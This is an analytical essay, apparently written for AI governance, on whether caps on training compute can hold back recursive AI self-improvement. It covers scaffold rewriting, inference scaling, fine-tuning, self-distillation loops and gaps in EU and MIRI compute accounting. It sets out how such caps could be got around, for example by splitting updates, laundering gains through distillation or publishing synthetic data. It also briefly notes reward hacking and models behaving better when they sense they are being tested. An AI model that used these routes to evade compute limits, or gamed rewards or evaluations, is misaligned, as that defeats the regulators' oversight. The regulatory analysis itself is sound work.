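With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds. GPT-4 added standard search methods, such as genetic algorithms. An improver developed on one puzzle also beat the original on five others, by 1.5 to 54 points. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models, the same procedure made the results worse. Zelikman and colleagues did not consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the model itself never changed.

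The Darwin Gödel Machine has had many successors. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools during a task.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain so far. Its agents look at more evidence before each edit by comparing their failures on different tasks or two agents' attempts at the same task. Changes to the scaffold alone raised an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. That is higher than the score of GPT-5, which has over a hundred times as many parameters by one outside estimate. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So a better scaffold can make up for a very large difference in model size on short programming exercises with clear tests.

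*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recursive system than the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which used a fixed procedure to decide what to improve. Hyperagents can rewrite that procedure too. While working on reviews of research papers and on a robotics problem, they built a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked.

The researchers then moved the agents to a new field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the median score was 63% with the improvement procedure the agents had developed, compared with zero with the original procedure. Part of this gain was trivial, because the starting agent had scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format.

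In a longer test of 200 rounds, agents with the improved procedure reached 64% and agents that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The better procedure made the search faster but did not clearly raise the level it reached. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not show unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Whether the gains level off

If the weights set a ceiling, scaffold improvements should fail on tasks too hard for the model. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, found this pattern in text-based games. A frozen DeepSeek model rewrote its scaffold between games, with its reasoning mode switched off during play so that longer thinking could not explain the gains. Progress rose by 39 percentage points in BabyAI, 33 in Crafter, 25 in TextWorld and 15 in MiniHack. It did not rise in NetHack, a much harder game.

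Zhou gives two reasons for such failures. A scaffold cannot supply an ability that the model lacks, and a system that almost never succeeds gets too little feedback to tell good edits from bad ones. Better feedback might solve the second problem, but solving the first would require different weights.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether improvement is running out, for a simple mathematical reason. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin consider a score that starts at V and cannot exceed B. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the gains in successive rounds, then:

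g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … ≤ B − V

Every benchmark has a maximum of 100%, so the gains must shrink towards zero even if the system's underlying ability keeps growing. After the Qwen model reached 93.3%, it could gain at most 6.7 more points.

The three researchers also looked at 401 real development sessions in which AI agents did the coding, and found that the amount of code changed fell steadily from one commit to the next. But programmers showed the same pattern before AI tools existed, so the decline is weak evidence of a limit in the model. The researchers propose a better experiment, which nobody has run. It would keep the model frozen, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve given many tries.

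Most runs are also short. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), one agent went through ten rounds and kept six of its changes. The researchers want longer runs to see what happens once the agent has fixed the obvious faults in its code.

People can also improve scaffolds, and they are still better than language models at some parts of the job. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which human-written instructions for particular kinds of task raised an agent's success rate by 16.2 points, while instructions written by language models had no measurable effect.

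These results suggest that frozen weights limit what a model can do, but nobody has measured that limit for a leading model. A regulator cannot assume that a model can do no more than it does with today's best scaffold.

### Ord's argument about inference

A model can also do better without any change to its code by using more compute on each task. It can reason for longer, make many attempts and keep the best, or divide work, including AI research, among many copies.

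Repeated attempts can greatly raise the chance of success when something can check the answers. If attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − 0.95^k. Sixty attempts give a chance of about 95% and use sixty times the compute of one attempt.

In practice the attempts are not independent, and there is often no way to check them. One alternative is a majority vote, which works only if the copies make different mistakes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* tested 30 agents from one model family on 55 software problems. On 42% of the problems, more than half of the agents failed. The average agent failed on 36%, so a vote would not have helped.

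The philosopher Toby Ord argued that extra inference could defeat rules based on training compute, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He drew on earlier estimates that ten times as much inference often improves results as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. As a rule of thumb, he suggested:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

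By the formula, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute (four orders of magnitude) would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP. Its training compute would be below the thresholds in the European and Californian laws, but it would perform like a model well above both.

Using 10,000 times the compute on every task would be far too expensive, but Ord points out that someone could do it for a few important ones. He acknowledges that the main weakness in the argument is that methods for using extra inference tend to plateau, after which more compute brings no improvement. He thought developers were raising these plateaus quickly. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model was still improving when it used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

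*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of the paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, states the conclusion more cautiously. Its abstract says that more inference could "potentially undermine" rules based on training compute, where the earlier version said it would "derail" them.

Extra inference per task also reduces the number of tasks a model can do at once. If each task needed 100 times the usual inference, the computers that trained the example model could do only 1% as many tasks at the same time.

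### Testing the trade-off on benchmark questions

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument on public data. He did the work during a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposed treaty depends on training caps. He compared each model's score on four benchmarks with its estimated training compute and the number of tokens it generated during the test. The benchmarks cover difficult science and mathematics questions and reasoning about long documents.

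Scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened in every half-year period he examined. Models with more training compute generally scored higher at a given number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they kept improving up to larger token budgets. But the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend over time.

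To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, a factor of about 25. This is almost exactly what Ord's rule implies, since 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. But Ruiloba Portilla's own token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which suggests that inference is a somewhat better substitute for training compute than either of them says.

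The trade looks even better when measured in FLOP, because smaller models use less compute per token. If both models had the example's ratio of training tokens to parameters, the one with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the active parameters. It would need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute to generate 14 times as many tokens. This correction is rough because real models vary in their ratio of training tokens to parameters.

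He also compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. It scored higher at every token budget, but the benefit of extra tokens varied widely between benchmarks. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests how agents deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. Longer reasoning seems to help a small model most on tasks already within its reach.

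These results are evidence against the idea that inference can replace any amount of training, but the data are limited and most of the training figures are estimates. The flattening also comes from comparing different models that used different numbers of tokens, and some of the models that used the most may have been inefficient. A cleaner test would give one model increasingly large token budgets. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, which are one of the main ways to use extra compute.

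### Long tasks need large budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run experiments of this cleaner kind. In *More compute, more capability*, it raised the token budget step by step on tasks where an agent can act, see the result and correct its mistakes.

One of these tasks, a simulated cyberattack named "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a lower limit would not have detected an ability that the model already had.

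Shorter cyber tasks showed the same effect, with about 8% of them needing at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated the longest tasks the leading models could complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14, with no change to the weights.

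This is a much better return than one would expect from Ruiloba Portilla's flattening curves. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. On a science question, more thinking eventually stops helping, whereas an agent attacking a computer network has many separate steps to carry out and can check each one. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations without such checks, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

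In both studies, better models made better use of extra tokens. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, newer models gained more than older ones. AISI did not separate the effect of more training compute from that of better training methods, so the finding supports a training cap only to the extent that more compute caused the larger gains.

The budgets are large for a test but tiny compared with training. Thirty million tokens take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP on the example model. The model's pretraining compute would be enough for about 1.7 million attempts at "The Last Ones".

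### What a training cap leaves available

Suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP stops developers from training anything larger than the example model. The table shows how much training compute a new model would need to match the example if the new model used extra inference compute. The three exchange rates are the low end of the range Ord cites, his rule of thumb, and the rate calculated from Ruiloba Portilla's token counts.

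| Extra inference per task | 0.5 orders of training per order of inference | 0.7 (Ord's rule) | 0.86 (Ruiloba Portilla's token counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| 100 times | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 times | 3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |

The first row is fairly well supported. The last row goes far beyond the 14-fold difference in the GPQA data and doesn't account for plateaus. Extra inference is probably worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, and perhaps somewhat more on long tasks whose steps the agent can check. Extra inference may be worth almost nothing on tasks where the model gets no useful feedback. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to use extra inference, in which the best gained only 7.1 points with about 20 times the compute.

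Better scaffolds add to this, but nobody has a good way to convert their gains into training compute. Adding the two would also count some gains twice, since many improved scaffolds work partly by making more attempts. Zhou cites a study in which automatic scaffold improvement sometimes did no better than simply increasing inference.

A cap on training compute would therefore hold back an AI that has reached the limits of its weights, but those limits may be well above what it can do when the cap takes effect. A regulator who wants to keep AI less capable than a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have to set the cap at about 10^25 FLOP or lower to account for the gains from inference compute alone. A cap based on how models perform in tests with small token budgets would be too high.

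### What a limit on inference would need

A limit on tokens per task would be the most direct answer. Going by AISI's results, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would restrict the leading models to cyber tasks of about two hours. But an agent could save its notes when the budget ran out and continue in a new session, or split the job among several copies, so the limit would have to cover every session and copy that worked on the same project. A company could do this for an AI it runs on its own computers, but it would be much harder for a cloud provider that sees only separate requests.

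Limits on hardware avoid having to decide what counts as one task, but they would have to be extremely low. Processing 50 million tokens a day on the example model takes an average of about 1.2 × 10^14 operations a second, around an eighth of the peak speed of a single H100. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep 16 of these chips without declaring them. Even at a tenth of the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for such a cluster, it could process the tokens for about 14 tasks of that size every day. Inference is also easier than training to spread over several sites, so inspectors could not rely on finding one large data centre.

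Any fixed budget would loosen over time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, through smaller models, better hardware and better methods. A limit in dollars would soon permit far more than intended. A limit in tokens or FLOP would last longer, but regulators would still have to lower it as models did more with each token.

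Ord sees a more basic difficulty in limiting inference, because such a limit has to depend on how people use a model, while current rules apply to the model regardless of its use. As a possible compromise, he suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them make good use of large amounts of inference. This rule would still apply to models rather than to their use, although regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training count.

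Scaffolds would need a separate trigger for safety assessments. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin note in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that AI companies tend to schedule these assessments around training, so a scaffold that changes between two assessments goes unexamined. A developer could instead repeat the assessments after any major change to the scaffold, allowing as many tokens as a determined user could afford.

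## Checking the limit against fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Scaffolds and longer thinking can improve an AI's performance only up to a point if its weights stay the same. Post-training improves the weights, and it takes so much less compute than pretraining that a cap low enough to stop new pretraining runs may still allow a self-improving AI to do a lot of post-training.

### Cheap ways to change a model's weights

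Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on a small set of chosen examples. The training program takes a question with a good answer and adjusts the weights to make each token of that answer more likely. Someone or something has to supply the good answers. In distillation, they come from a stronger model, called the teacher, and the model trained to copy them is called the student.

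Reinforcement learning requires a way to check answers, but it doesn't need example answers to copy. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns little from it. Generating a token takes 2 operations per active parameter and training on it takes another 6, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens on the example model takes about 8 × 10^15 FLOP. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to teach a model to think for longer. The model can imitate long chains of reasoning through fine-tuning, or develop its own through reinforcement learning.

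Low-rank adapters save memory with any of these methods. A network with a width of 10,000 contains many square grids of 10,000 × 10,000 weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all 100 million numbers in such a grid, W. The adapter method freezes W and adds the product of two thin grids:

new weights = W + B × A

If B is 10,000 × 16 and A is 16 × 10,000, together they hold 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% as many as W. The computer stores gradients and other working values only for these. Fine-tuning the example model this way would take roughly 205 gigabytes for the weights and adapters instead of 1,600 or more, so a limit on a cluster's memory hardly restricts it. A limit in FLOP restricts it more, because adapters save only about a third of the arithmetic.

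### What a thousand examples can do

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a model reason at length. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer to each. They then picked 1,000 of these, favouring clean, difficult questions from 50 subject areas.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on the 1,000 examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the example model's pretraining compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars.

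The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The fine-tuned model solved 15. Adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning could make it continue, which raised the total to 17. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, rose from 49.0% to 59.6%.

The model probably had most of this ability already. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, and nearly half of Gemini's answers to them were wrong. Training on all 59,000 worked little better. The examples seem instead to have taught the model to try an approach, check it and start again if necessary. Still, extra inference alone did not match the fine-tuning, even when Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original model up to 64 attempts at each problem and took a majority vote.

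When the researchers picked 1,000 examples at random, or took the ones with the longest reasoning, results on the contest problems were about 30% worse on average than with the carefully chosen set. Choosing examples well takes thought but very little compute, so an AI researcher could do it under almost any cap.

The recipe also works quickly in other fields. *m1* (2025) applied it to medical reasoning. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took a few hours on 16 H100s, or less than about 10^20 FLOP.

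DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, distilled its R1 model into a student using 800,000 examples. The student scored 72.6% on the same contest, well above s1's 56.7%, so a large set of examples from a strong teacher can improve a student more than a small one. But s1 and the R1 student both scored below their respective teachers, Gemini (60.0%) and R1 (79.8%).

Distillation therefore looks like a way to spread ability that some model already has while using little compute. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, it can multiply a small company's effective compute severalfold. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind the American leaders and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow those leaders closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference,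 because followers also copy proven methods, buy similar training data and pick up leaked ideas. The strongest model trained before a cap took effect could still teach every weaker one. An AI trying to surpass the strongest model would need another source of good answers.

### A model that writes its own examples

One possible source is the model itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) presents SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own fine-tuning data. In one experiment, the model had to learn the contents of a passage well enough to answer questions about it later, without the text in front of it:

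1. The model reads the passage and writes several "self-edits", each a set of training examples. In some tasks it also chooses settings for the training.
2. Software fine-tunes the model on each self-edit.
3. The software tests each resulting version on questions about the passage.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write self-edits like the ones that led to good scores.

Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and SEAL's examples worked better than ones written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model could now recall facts that it could not recall before, so SEAL did add something to the weights, but those facts came from the passages. The reinforcement learning improved the model's ability to turn a text into useful training material. That skill is more relevant to recursive self-improvement because it makes later updates better.

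*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which builds on SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that gathers new data or rewrites the scaffold. But in both projects the model controls only the data and the settings, and a fixed procedure carries out the update. The search also multiplies the compute, since every self-edit the system tries needs its own fine-tune and test.

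### Similar loss, very different scores

These experiments used small models. For leading models, the strongest evidence that post-training matters comes from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed using pretraining loss as a limit, and Kaplan replied by comparing that loss with scores for overall ability. The loss describes the model at the end of pretraining, so later reinforcement learning does not change it.

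OpenAI had published the loss of 13 of its models. As Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain, the company measured all of them on the same data from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. For ability, Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* report these values:

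| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 22 points is about a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

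Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index. The scores do not seem to be a quirk of that version, since o1 scores 142.67 and o3 scores 147.06 on Epoch AI's public one.

Some of the gain comes from inference, because o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer. The s1 experiment suggests that a model needs suitable training to use that time well. The comparison cannot show how much training and inference each contributed, or separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other changes in post-training. Kaplan concludes only that a model's loss sets a lower bound but no upper bound on its ability.

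The timing of progress fits his view. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025. Others have attributed Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI coding agents, but nostalgebraist suggests it was the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. If that is right, the recent acceleration is better evidence that post-training can raise ability a lot, and weaker evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development.

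It makes little difference to a regulator whether o3's reasoning was new or latent in its pretrained weights, because nobody had found a way to get it out of GPT-4o. The distinction matters more for predicting how long such gains can continue, because reinforcement learning would eventually stop producing them if it only brought out latent ability.

### How much compute the reinforcement learning took

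This reinforcement learning would count toward a cap on all training compute, but not toward a cap on pretraining alone. Companies seldom disclose how much compute they use for it. According to IT之家, the large AI developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

The few available figures allow a wide range for the compute used in post-training. Anthropic says that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, which sets an upper bound for the reinforcement learning in those models. According to a comment on the forum page *tdko's shortform*, xAI used similar amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning when it trained Grok, but this is second-hand evidence about one company. If other companies have done the same, Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% is badly out of date for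 leading models.

Suppose the developer of the example model used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, for a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 FLOP on all training compute would force the developer to halve that total by pretraining a smaller model, doing less reinforcement learning, or both. A cap of 10^25 FLOP on pretraining alone would require no change, because the pretraining run would already be within it.

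Kaplan warns that restricting only pretraining could make developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. A badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour was somewhat less common in models with larger pretraining, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so part of this difference may be because they behave better when observed.

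### Training a model on its own best answers

A student model usually performs worse than its teacher, but a model can be its own teacher if it gets much more time to think. It works on many problems at length, a program keeps the best answers, and training teaches the model to produce answers of that quality without thinking as long. The improved model then thinks at length about harder problems, and the process repeats. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification, where amplification is the extra inference and distillation is the training that follows.

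The model case is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Ord's paper for Forethought explains how it worked:

1. A neural network takes a board position and estimates how likely a skilled player is to choose each move and who will win.
2. A search program calls the network thousands of times to explore moves and countermoves. With the search, the network plays much better than it does alone.
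3. Two copies of the network, both using the search, play 25,000 games against each other.
4. Training brings the network's first guesses closer to the moves that the search preferred, and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next round.

After 36 hours the system was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get much better at predicting the results of its own search.

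Go players measure strength in Elo ratings. The best humans have ratings in the low 3,000s, and the version that beat Lee had 3,739. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, so the network alone played at about the level of a human professional. A player who is D points weaker than an opponent has an expected score of:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

By this formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Training had built much of the search's skill into the weights, but far from all of it. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, so the skill in its weights was new.

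Ord thinks the same process might work for language models. The starting model would reason at length, as o1 does, and its successor would learn to give the final answers without the hidden reasoning. He argues that this would be a form of recursive self-improvement because the AI would be using its abilities to increase them. Earlier examples had improved only at a single game or a narrow skill and were limited by the abilities that hadn't improved, whereas a language model could become better at thinking in general. Each round might also take much less time than a new pretraining run.

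He is unsure whether the process would work. It could level off quickly, take too many rounds, need ever larger models to learn what the amplified ones can do, or require years of engineering.

A cap's effect on such a loop depends heavily on which compute it counts. Suppose that in each round the example model makes ten attempts at each of a million problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer keeps the best attempt at each problem, shortens it to 1,000 tokens and trains the model on the result, which takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Inference therefore uses about 97% of the compute. A total limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow 166 rounds if it counted only training, but four if it also counted generating the attempts.

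Nobody outside the companies can tell how far any of them has taken this. Ruiloba Portilla found circumstantial evidence in the size of recent models. For any amount of training compute, one number of parameters gives the lowest loss. Developers have been making models smaller than that, and the ratio of their size to that number has halved about every 15 months. Smaller models cost less to run, so it is cheaper to generate large numbers of long answers for training. He concludes that the conditions for the loop are in place, though he cannot detect the loop itself from his data. This evidence is weak, because developers would have good reason to make models smaller anyway to serve many millions of customers.

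### Where nobody can check the answers

AlphaGo Zero's games could be scored without error, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Checks in mathematics and programming are almost as reliable, so a model can generate many solutions, discard those that fail and train on the rest. Most other fields lack such reliable checks, so a model that trains on its own answers risks learning its own mistakes.

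Several people interviewed by Transformer think this would slow self-improvement considerably. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, says that AI research depends on skills that lack good data, such as judging which experiments are worth running or managing a huge computing cluster. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and he thinks collecting it would take months or years. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, says the work depends on scarce human experts and that companies that rush it will "just produce slop". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need enormous numbers of examples of expert work in every field.

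Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic. People learn to drive in about 20 hours, so he thinks that far more efficient ways of learning must exist and that AI researchers would probably find them quickly. A model that learned as efficiently as people do could learn a new field from only a little human data.

Nathan Lambert raises a different problem in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a test score, but improving that number doesn't always make a model more useful. He says more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. Each round of training on checkable tasks could run into this problem.

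These doubts are strongest for fields such as management or law, and weaker for the parts of AI research that produce a clear score, such as making a program run faster or lowering a model's loss. Those parts are also the most useful to an AI trying to get around a compute cap.

### What a cap of 10^23 FLOP allows

The treaty drafted at MIRI would cap each post-training run at 10^23 FLOP. Training the example model takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so one run could cover about 1.7 × 10^11 tokens. The table shows how many updates of each kind would fit within the cap. It scales the s1 fine-tune up to the size of the example model and assumes 10,000 tokens for each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

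| Update to the example model | Compute (FLOP) | Number that fit under 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune like s1 | 3 × 10^19 | About 3,300 |
| Fine-tune on 10^9 tokens | 6 × 10^20 | 166 |
| Train on 800,000 long answers from a teacher | 5 × 10^21 | 20 |
| One round of training on its own best answers, including generation | 2 × 10^22 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning equal to pretraining | 10^25 | None |

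Reinforcement learning on the scale reported for Grok would exceed the cap by a factor of 100, but the cap would still allow a good deal of smaller-scale reinforcement learning. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, 10^23 FLOP is enough to generate and train on about 12.5 million attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues describe DeepSeek's R1 as matching o1 after reinforcement learning on "millions of samples". A single run within the cap might therefore be enough to turn an older model like GPT-4o into something like o1, a gain of 15.5 points on Anthropic's index. This comparison is rough because the length and difficulty of the attempts matter as well as their number.

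The cap allows even more training for smaller models, since a model with a third of the active parameters can train on three times as many tokens for the same compute.

### The European rule on modified models

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

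For the example model, a third of the training compute is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 33 times the cap in MIRI's draft. A company could run more than 5,000 fine-tunes of 10^9 tokens with that much. The Commission is surely right to expect a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but much smaller ones can too. In the example's proportions, a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 10^24 FLOP to train, and a third of that is more than 30,000 times what the s1 fine-tune took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit, because most companies that fine-tune models won't have to take on a provider's duties.

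The rule does not apply to the original developer. Anything that developer does to the model after its main pretraining run starts, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. An AI that improved itself inside the company that built it would therefore never legally become a new model, however much it changed. But if the model was above the 10^25 threshold, the company would have to keep assessing the model's risks throughout.

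A developer whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP has to keep a running total of the model's training compute and notify the Commission if later training takes it above that threshold. Under the guidelines, if a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the total. If a developer merges the weights of several models, the compute used to train each one counts. Most of the compute in the loop described above would therefore count.

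A self-improving AI could benefit from some of the exclusions. The total leaves out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer could exclude the compute used to generate its training data by publishing the data. The total also leaves out the training of a teacher model used for distillation. Failed experiments are exempt if they contribute only through "lessons learnt by humans". Read literally, this would not exempt experiments whose lessons an AI learned and applied, but the Commission was probably thinking of human researchers when it wrote the phrase.

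### Adding up small updates

The post-training cap in MIRI's draft applies to each run, so an AI could stay below it indefinitely by splitting a large update into small ones. The obvious remedy is to record all the compute that has gone into a model since some starting date and apply the cap to the total. If the example model were fine-tuned on 10^9 tokens every day, its total would reach 10^23 FLOP after 167 days.

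The record has to include updates that the developer throws away. Suppose an AI makes 100 copies of itself, fine-tunes each in a different way and keeps the best. A record of only the surviving copy would show one fine-tune instead of 100.

Distillation creates a harder problem. A developer could use the whole budget on one copy of the example model, then train a fresh copy of the original on 800,000 answers from the improved one. Generating those answers and training on them takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the fresh copy would acquire much of the improvement with only 6% of the budget on its record. To prevent this, the record would have to include the post-training of any model that supplied training data, which is difficult when the data comes from another company's model or the public internet.

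Measurement error can also hide small updates. The European guidelines accept estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. For the example model, a 30% error is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30 times MIRI's post-training cap. Detecting small updates would require measuring post-training compute separately from pretraining compute, and much more precisely.

A permanent budget would eventually stop harmless changes too, such as fixing a security flaw or updating a model's knowledge of current events. Regulators could approve exceptions or renew the budget each year. But an annual budget of 10^23 FLOP would let the AI keep improving its weights, using 1% of its original pretraining compute each year.

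Counting the compute of all updates together would therefore restrict sustained reinforcement learning and repeated rounds of self-training, if the record covered generated data, discarded copies and teacher models. It would do little about fine-tunes as small as s1, since the example model could receive one every day for about nine years before reaching 10^23 FLOP. The safest course for a regulator is to assume that developers will find the best of these fine-tunes, and to judge a model by what it can do after someone has tried hard to improve it.

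## Checking the limit against more efficient training methods

Unlike a fine-tune, which changes an existing model, a better training method lets a developer build a stronger new model with the same number of FLOP. A fixed cap therefore permits more capable models as methods improve. An AI that invents such a method can obey the cap and still train a successor better than itself.

If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by the same factor r every year, a cap erodes like this:

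compute the old method would have needed = cap × r^t after t years

years until the cap admits a given model = log(compute that model took ÷ cap) ÷ log(r)

Everything depends on r. Published estimates for language models range from about 1.6 to 60.

### Measuring the rate

The usual figure of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Anson Ho and others published in 2024. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much of the models' improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. By their estimate, pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient over the period, which is a factor of 2.83 per year.

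The two causes are hard to separate because the models with the newest methods usually also had the most compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this overlap might cut the total about tenfold. The yearly rate would then be a little over 2.

A different approach gives about 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, the forerunner of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F in this way:

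C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation share the same data and training recipe. k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that yearly rise by k and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297 / 0.168), which means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

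The answer is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also followed the models with the best methods of their time, whether or not those models were the most capable, and got 9. Unlike the older estimate, theirs includes post-training and the benefit of longer reasoning, so adding the gains from extra inference on top of a factor of 6 counts some of those gains twice.

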